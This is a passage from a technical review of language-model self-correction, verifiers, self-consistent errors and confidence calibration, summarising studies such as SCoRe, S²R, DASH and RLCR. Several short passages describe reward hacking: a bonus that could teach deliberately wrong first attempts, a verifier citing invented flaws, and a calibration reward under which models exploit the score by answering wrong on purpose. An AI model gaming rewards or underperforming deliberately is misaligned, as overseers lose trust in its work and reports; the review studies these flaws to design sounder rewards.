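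SCoRe makes correction the more rewarding strategy in two stages. The first stage rewards right second attempts but penalises any drift in the first attempt from the original model's behaviour, so the model can gain only by revising better. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α at 2, a second attempt earns 3 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for spoiling one. Repeating a wrong answer earns nothing.

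The bonus could teach a model to get its first attempt wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 across both attempts, while two right answers score 2. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

SCoRe reduced the harm rate (the share of right answers that revision made wrong) from 30% to 2.3% and raised the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision corrected) from 10% to 14.5%. Most of the improvement in revision therefore came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revision would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 86%.

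Some of the gain came simply from more training on mathematics. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model on single attempts, it solved 309 problems at the first try, 13 fewer than the SCoRe model solved with two attempts. Without the bonus, SCoRe solved nine fewer problems, and without the first stage it solved 15 fewer. These are small differences on 500 problems. The effect was larger in programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, a model trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second, while the untrained model went from 53.7% to 56.7%.

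After this training, revising answers can also be a better use of computation than generating more independent ones. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the responses for revisions raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so further rounds may work less well.

### S²R and rewards for accurate checks

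*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide how many attempts to make. The model solves the problem and checks its solution. If it judges the solution incorrect, it tries again; otherwise it stops.

Training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with about 3,100 example traces. Each contained one to four attempts, with more for harder problems. The failed attempts came from the model, but it was trained only on the checks and the final correct solution so that it did not learn to imitate its own mistakes. In the reinforcement learning stage, one version rewarded each correct solution and each check whose verdict matched the answer key, while another rewarded only the final solution.

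Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MATH500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.4% with rewards for every step, or 84.4% with a reward for the final solution alone, so the gain in accuracy did not require rewarding checks separately. Most of the gain from fine-tuning was not specific to self-correction, because fine-tuning on the same number of long traces from another reasoning model reached 80.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 48.0% to 49.6% after fine-tuning and 55.0% after reinforcement learning.

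Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of checking an answer. Models tend to solve the problem again and compare the results, but they can instead examine the answer without solving the problem again. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recognised 91% of right first answers but only 57% of wrong ones when it solved the problem again, compared with 83% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones when it examined the answer. At these rates, if 80 of 100 first answers are right, solving again misses about nine errors and rejects about seven right answers, while examining the answer misses about six errors and rejects about 14 right answers.

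Ma and colleagues chose the second kind for training because its verdicts were more balanced. They suggest that a model solving the problem again is influenced by its earlier solution and so tends to confirm it.

### DASH and credit for parts of a trace

DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop*, trains the model to stop reconsidering answers that are already right. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a trace the same signal. So if the model finds the right answer and later abandons it, GRPO discourages the steps that led to the right answer as much as the later steps where the model went wrong.

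DASH searches the trace for phrases such as "the answer is" and compares each stated answer with the answer key. These statements divide the trace into segments. Each segment gets a positive signal if it leads to a right answer and a negative signal if it leads to a wrong one. Repeated confirmations get a smaller reward each time.

Suppose the right answer is 279, and a model states 279 three times before changing to 280. With an ordinary signal of −1, GRPO would discourage the whole trace equally. If each repeated confirmation earns half as much as the one before, DASH gives these signals:

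| Part of the trace | Signal |
|---|---|
| Up to the first 279 | +0.1 |
| First confirmation | +1 |
| Second confirmation | +0.5 |
| Change to 280 | −1, growing to −3 |

The first check gets full credit, later checks get less, and the penalty for abandoning the right answer grows as the model continues. The whole trace also earns partial credit, with more if it ends sooner after reaching the right answer. This partial credit matters most to the result, since removing it lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 points when later checks kept full credit.

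The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and the algorithms GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias related to response length. The version of DASH for Dr. GRPO omits the growing penalty.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.65% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 56.95% |
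| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.45% |

DASH's average gains are small, and on AIME 2025 it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points when added to Dr. GRPO. When added to GRPO, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points with an OLMo model and 4.1 points with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It did not save tokens, since responses were 0.03% longer than with Dr. GRPO alone.

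What changed was the content of the reasoning. *Know When to Stop* measures this with signals that play no part in the training reward. Repetition is the largest overlap in wording between separate passages. Hedging, abandonment and contradiction are counts of particular phrases:

| Signal | Typical phrases | Dr. GRPO | With DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging, per 100 tokens | "wait", "hmm", "not sure" | 0.61 | 0.53 |
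| Abandonment, per trace | "dead end", "let me try another" | 1.80 | 1.07 |
| Contradiction, per trace | "this is impossible", "can't be right" | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The study interprets the rise in contradictions as the model detecting more of its errors and resolving them. Correct traces from DASH did contain about twice as many resolved contradictions as those from GRPO (0.92 per trace against 0.47). But on AIME 2025, contradictions rose by a third while accuracy fell, so more contradictions do not always mean better correction.

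On the earlier AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, for example, the original model found the right answer, 279, but kept verifying it until it ran out of tokens. After DASH training, the model checked its answer once and then gave it.

DASH can learn only from traces that state an answer before the end, and it provides no training signal for the reasoning before the first answer if every stated answer is wrong. NVIDIA's token-by-token training, described earlier, covers the whole trace but needs a suitable teacher model.

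### A verifier trained on expert judgements

Proofs often have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model to grade them. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The closer the model's score was to the mathematicians', the more reward it received.

Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. After they added its judgements to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself scored that quality, so the gain is weaker evidence than new human ratings would be.

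They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it, with the reward

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The model earns a reward of 0.24 for a fundamentally flawed proof if it admits the flaws and explains them well, but nothing if it calls the proof perfect. It earns 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. The model therefore gains by admitting an error, and gains more by fixing it before finishing. Earlier work had obtained good results from self-verification in a number game where checking is simple, but this method applies the idea to proofs that are hard to check.

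For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

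A trained verifier falls somewhere between a second opinion and an outside check. Its standards originally came from mathematicians, but in the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs automatically. The final model both wrote and checked the competition proofs. If each of the 64 checks had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all of them would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the flaw came from a misconception that the model still had when checking, all 64 could miss it.

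### Checks that do not share the model's errors

A reviewer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions incorrectly. A reviewer that misses a fifth of these errors leaves four undetected, while one that makes most of the same mistakes and misses four-fifths leaves 16. Asking the same model again is therefore not a reliable way to find its systematic errors.

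A calculator, a program test or a proof checker can catch errors that the model might repeat on another attempt, because its result does not depend on the model's own judgement. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a number n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The model reached 192 but wrongly gave its remainder as 1. Setting n to 2 does give 192, and dividing that by 7 on a calculator gives a remainder of 3.

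Program tests cover only the cases they include, and faulty tests can reject correct work, as the audit of SciCode showed. A numerical check can refute a general claim with one counterexample, but a few successful cases usually do not prove it.

A proof checker such as Lean checks the whole argument, accepting a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. According to noze's company article *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture. Otherwise Lean may verify a true theorem about something else. Readers must also look for the word "sorry", which marks a missing proof. Any results that depend on it assume the unproved statement is true.

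### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

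OpenAI warned that some results had been checked more than others and that some without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

The sign error alone does not show whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had formal proofs. Lean would have rejected the invalid argument, but a formal proof may cover only part of a manuscript. The withdrawals therefore do not show that formally checked results failed. Three withdrawals in one day also do not establish an error rate for the whole release.

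### When models fail to use accurate feedback

When an outside check finds an error, the model still has to fix it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten more attempts at questions they had answered wrongly. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer, and a filter removed the answer if it appeared. The experiment covered nine tasks and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

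Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the Claude models' remaining errors on four of the tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors, depending on the model and task, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Its labels matched human judgements in 96% of the sampled cases. The 100% figures are less reliable because they come from small sets of unsolved questions, including those left from AIME's 30 problems.

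The problem is especially clear on multiple-choice questions. GPQA questions usually have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt. When Llama 4 Maverick was told only that its answer was wrong, it reached 85.9% accuracy within the allowed attempts, and detailed feedback raised this to 96.5%. Models often kept returning to one or two options.

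Confidence did not explain this resistance to feedback. On five-digit multiplication, the average probability of the tokens in the first response had no significant relationship with accuracy after feedback, so an entropy threshold would have been a poor way to predict which answers the models would correct. Raising the temperature in each round made answers more varied but barely more accurate. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but the models still fell short of the target.

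Feedback from a language model can be unclear even when the model has the right answer. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using simple programs to report every remaining error. They gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules and allowed up to eight revisions. Some tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular places, or combined a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. Each kind of task had 480 cases, and a response succeeded only if it satisfied every rule at once.

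| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The best models almost always succeeded, so language models don't inevitably fail to use accurate feedback. But these tasks are much simpler than finding a missing idea in a proof, and many smaller models still failed them.

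Differences in the first drafts do not explain the gaps. On the exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases when revising its own drafts, while Qwen3-14B succeeded in only 17.1% with the same drafts. Some models' revisions hardly varied with the size of the requested change. For requests ranging from 10 fewer words to 20 more, Qwen3-30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero.

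In many failed revisions, the model was stuck in a loop, resubmitting an identical draft. This happened in 84.8% of failed attempts on exact length, 78.7% on required words and 90.2% on combined rules. The last three drafts were the same in about half or more of the failures on each kind of task. The checker had correctly marked the work as unfinished, but the model made no further progress.

To test whether the conversation history kept these loops going, the researchers removed all but the current draft and feedback. On selected exact-length cases, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of escaping the repetition at the next step by 42.2 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the escape rate rose by 49.2 points and the success rate by 5.0, to 8.3%. In some other combinations of model and task, removing the history made escape less likely.

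## How to tell reliable reasoning from consistent reasoning

A model that keeps submitting the same draft is easy to mistake for one that is correct when no checker can reject the draft. Agreement, confidence, fluency and accuracy therefore need to be measured separately. Agreement is the share of a model's responses to a question that give the same answer. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer or states in words. Fluency is how clear and complete the written reasoning seems. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

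Any of these can change while the others stay the same. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) had a language model judge the reasoning behind right answers from five small models. Depending on the model and its numerical precision, 10.6% to 32.0% of responses reached the right answer through reasoning that was incomplete or impossible to verify.

Agreement can also rise without accuracy improving. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times. On 60 questions, eight responses are right and the other two give different wrong answers. On the remaining 40, three responses are right, five share one wrong answer and two give other wrong answers. Training then makes the model always give its most common answer, as the sharpening theorem predicts. Its responses to each question now all agree, but accuracy is still 60%.

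| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 60% | 60% |
| Questions where the most common answer is right | 60 | 60 |
| Average agreement with the most common answer | 68% | 100% |
| Questions where all ten responses share a wrong answer | 0 | 40 |
| Semantic entropy on the 60 questions, in bits | 0.92 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy on the 40 questions, in bits | 1.69 | 0 |

Before training, an entropy threshold of 1.3 bits would have picked out all 40 questions that the model tends to get wrong, but after training no threshold could do so.

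### Semantic entropy and the errors it misses

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 as a way to detect errors. It can flag an answer whose meaning varies from one response to the next, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call the repeated mistakes self-consistent errors. They took each model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested several detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied across samples. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

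| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their agreement across samples. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can look more suspect than the errors, which explains a score below 0.5. The other detectors' decline is more informative because none of them compares samples. Even the model's internal activations distinguish these errors from right answers less clearly.

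A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because it tends to make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The second model can be smaller. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the classifier's score on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

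### How repeated errors change with size and reasoning

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but semantic entropy misses a larger share of those that remain.

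Later work suggests that the effect of model size on the consistency of errors depends on question difficulty. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) finds that as models grow, their errors become more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on hard questions is noisy.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models typically repeat their few errors on the American law-school admission test in all five samples, so a majority vote cannot correct them. This was true of GPT-5's two errors on a 77-question test. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first answers included about 28 errors, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. Voting therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the errors, although the study calls the effect negligible because accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

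High agreement was a much worse guide to correctness in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Students on a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often, but both models were right on 48% of the questions.

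Reasoning itself makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated this effect with two Qwen3 models whose thinking mode can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong responses give the same answer. If six responses are wrong, and four give one answer and two another, that chance is

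(4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47

The table gives averages for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59% | 77% |

The chance also rose on all five benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter model. Because the models got fewer problems wrong with thinking on, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong responses in each mode. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

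This did not make voting less useful overall. Thinking reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were right from 36.9% to 13.6%, so there were fewer problems on which a shared error could make the vote wrong. On MATH500, a vote over eight responses removed about a quarter of the errors from reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Giving more weight to confident responses did not significantly beat an ordinary vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

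*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that answers with high agreement were right 42% to 83% of the time, or 1.2 to 3.6 times as often as answers in general. Agreement is still useful for deciding which answers to check first, but answers with high agreement are wrong too often to accept unchecked.

### Calibration after entropy training

Entropy minimisation makes a model more confident by design, so its effect on calibration depends on how much confidence rises on wrong answers. If the level of agreement in the worked example is taken as the model's confidence in its most common answer, the Brier score (lower is better) worsens from 0.12 to 0.40 even though accuracy does not change.

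Researchers have rarely measured this directly. Prabhudesai and colleagues show accuracy and confidence rising together during training, but an average over all answers could hide rising confidence in the wrong ones. Gao and colleagues leave the effect on calibration to future work. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor widened the gap in self-certainty between right and wrong answers, which is encouraging, but the result comes from a short run.

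Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the closest before-and-after comparison in *Less Data Approximates More*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for cybersecurity and ranked its answers to 500 questions by confidence, using a measure based on token probabilities. The table gives the average error rate for the single most confident answer and for the top 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Training | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
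|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.4% | 51.2% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 36.7% | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Intuitor | 28.3% | 25.4% | 24.9% |
| Distillation from verified reasoning | 23.8% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| HyTuning | 6.8% | 11.8% | 17.2% |

Before training, the model got 44% of all the questions wrong, so its most confident answers were wrong more often than average. Training with Intuitor more than halved the error rate among the most confident answers, but mainly by making the model more accurate overall. Afterwards, 25% to 30% of all answers were wrong, depending on the training data, so the most confident answers were about as likely to be wrong as any others.

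Ma and colleagues' own method, HyTuning, combines the self-certainty reward with distillation from a small set of verified reasoning traces. It gives the reward less weight when the reasoning does little to increase the model's confidence in its answer. After this training, confidence became informative about whether an answer was correct, although 4 of the 25 most confident answers (the top 5%) were still wrong. The exact error rates are uncertain because the top 5% contains so few answers.

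Rewarding correct answers can harm calibration too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* finds that GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident while narrowing the gap in average probability between its right and wrong responses. Without an explicit entropy term, such a reward also gives the model no reason to keep a variety of correct solutions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the best strategy is then to put all the probability on one correct solution, but this is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns just as much.

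### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can instead train a model to state its confidence and penalise it for being miscalibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces RLCR, which uses the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the model has probability p of being right, its average reward is highest when c equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore gains by reporting its true chance of success and by improving it. In the experiments, RLCR improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration.

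A small change to this reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have this flaw. Suppose the confidence penalty counts double. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, honest effort with 30% confidence earns an average of

0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12

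A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by not trying. A penalty weight of 1 or less avoids this. Researchers found that models exploited flawed rewards on practical datasets, while rewards designed to prevent this were resistant.

The results of calibration training vary. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that most errors after training had a stated confidence of 50% or less, and that strongly confident errors fell more than tenfold. But *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B was trained with a reward like RLCR's, its average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned.

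Low entropy may be part of the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models trained with RLCR and similar methods rarely sample different confidence values, because entropy is low at the tokens where they state confidence. Training improved the Brier score and calibration error, but confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning the models before this training to use a wider range of values doubled the number they sampled per question and improved all three measures.

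RLCR needs correct answers for training, and calibration learned on one subject may not transfer to another. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen3-8B model calibrated on mathematics still had a calibration error of 0.73 on factual questions. The paper's method, TTCL, reduced this to 0.29 by training on the new questions without their answers. TTCL rewards the model's most common answer and trains its stated confidence in each answer to match the share of responses that give that answer. If seven of ten responses give the same answer, the target confidence for that answer is 70%.

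This target fails for self-consistent errors, because an answer that appears in all ten responses gets a target of 100% whether it is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that training can make all responses converge on the same wrong answer, with confidence near 1. To slow this convergence, they take the targets from responses collected in earlier passes through the questions. They also prove that TTCL's calibration objective differs from the ideal objective by at most twice the average gap between agreement and the true chance of being right. In the worked example after sharpening, that gap is 0.4, so the limit is 0.8 on a scale that runs only to 1.

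On AIME 2024, the method reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.74 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 20.4% to 28.3%. This suggests that agreement between responses was a much better guide to correctness than the model's original stated confidence, though it cannot reveal errors that every response shares.

### Fluent reflection, repeated mistakes

A model can explain a rule clearly and still break it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write clear, original questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question must have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5.

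Three language models judged the results, and a question counted as failed if any of them found a fault. The original model then explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. Reflection raised the average pass rate from 23.0% to 44.1%. But when a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before in 484 of 567 cases (85.4%). Chance alone would have produced a repeat in 74.7% of cases, because a few types of failure were very common.

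The 85.4% figure excludes successful retries. Judging from the counts, there were about 790 retries. A little over a quarter succeeded, and about three in five repeated the original type of failure.

Much of the improvement may have come from having another try. If each retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, the pass rate would have reached about 41%. A plain instruction to replace the failed questions did about as well as two of the three reflection prompts. Reasoning models and other models both improved by about 22 points on average.

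The fluent explanations could be wrong. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. The riddle is actually one of the test's standard questions. On the retry, the model gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

Weatherhead and colleagues retried only the questions that had failed, so their experiment cannot show whether reflection makes good work worse. The models also knew from the judges' verdicts which questions to replace, which they would not know in an ordinary self-critique pass. Those verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones.

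### When revisions settle down

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) measured how much a text changes when a model revises it repeatedly. He ran 144 sequences of ten rounds on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, covering arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

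Normalised edit distance measured how much the text changed between rounds, by counting the changes needed to turn one text into the next and adjusting for length. Without a check, the average distance fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, with drops of 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. After an outside check, it rose from 0.148 to 0.190. On arithmetic and programming tasks without a check, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

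Edit distance shows whether a text is settling, not whether it is correct. A model can stop making changes because it has finished a correct proof or because it is stuck on a mistake. Changing "the answer is 12" to "the answer is 15" barely alters the text but may determine whether it is right. The rebound could also come from a model adding the result of the check to its answer without using it to correct anything.

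The instructions may have caused some of the decline, because they allowed the models to add new information only during the check. Many sequences also kept changing, and only 9 of GPT-4o mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's main criterion for having levelled off. In *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, a summary of the study, DeVilling acknowledges that the experiment did not include larger models and invites suggestions for a better measure of change.

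### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a control on runaway reasoning should count how many answers the control fixes and how many it breaks, not only the net change in accuracy. Training should be tested the same way. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems during majority-vote training and found that, in most combinations of model and benchmark, the models stopped solving far more problems than they learned to solve. Qwen3-4B largely avoided this because it already answered 74.4% of its problems reliably.

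The test should also compare the control with a majority vote over independent answers that uses the same amount of computation.

Calibration results should cover wrong answers separately and include a simple baseline. In Althoubi's experiments, response length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.965, because models tended to write more on problems they got wrong. Counts of hesitation words such as "maybe" and "wait" were predictive mainly because longer responses contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the AUROC for these counts fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after an adjustment for length.

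Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any confidence score can do, because lucky guesses look the same as wrong ones. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA were guesses. If the model guesses evenly among the options whenever it does not know the answer, no confidence score could exceed 0.735, so the score of 0.605 for agreement is less poor than it seems.

Responses that never finish should count as failures. Suppose one model finishes 80 of 100 problems and gets 72 right, while another finishes all 100 and gets 78 right. Counting only finished responses gives the first model 90% and the second 78%, even though the second solved more problems. This matters especially here because failure to finish is one of the problems the controls are meant to solve.

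Finally, the test should include several model families, since entropy training worked much better on Qwen models than on Llama. None of the main studies meets all of these conditions:

| Study | Conditions it meets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, on SCoRe | Counts fixed and broken answers; compares revision with voting at the same number of responses | One model family; no calibration results |
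| Zhang, on revision in 29 models | Counts fixed and broken answers; marks unreadable answers wrong; covers several families | No comparison with voting |
| NVIDIA, on Nemotron 3.5 Super | Counts attempts that never finish | One model |
| Weatherhead and colleagues | Compares reflection with plain retries; covers five developers' models | Cannot detect broken answers |
| DeVilling | Covers three developers' models | Main measure is change in the text |
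| Althoubi | Compares methods on the same responses; marks unreadable answers wrong; covers three families | Tests voting, not a control on reasoning |

Althoubi also recorded 16 numerical predictions before running the analyses that would test them. Five failed, and three of those failures forced Althoubi to rewrite or withdraw a claim. Recording predictions in advance would be especially useful for entropy training, where Gao and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the random seed.
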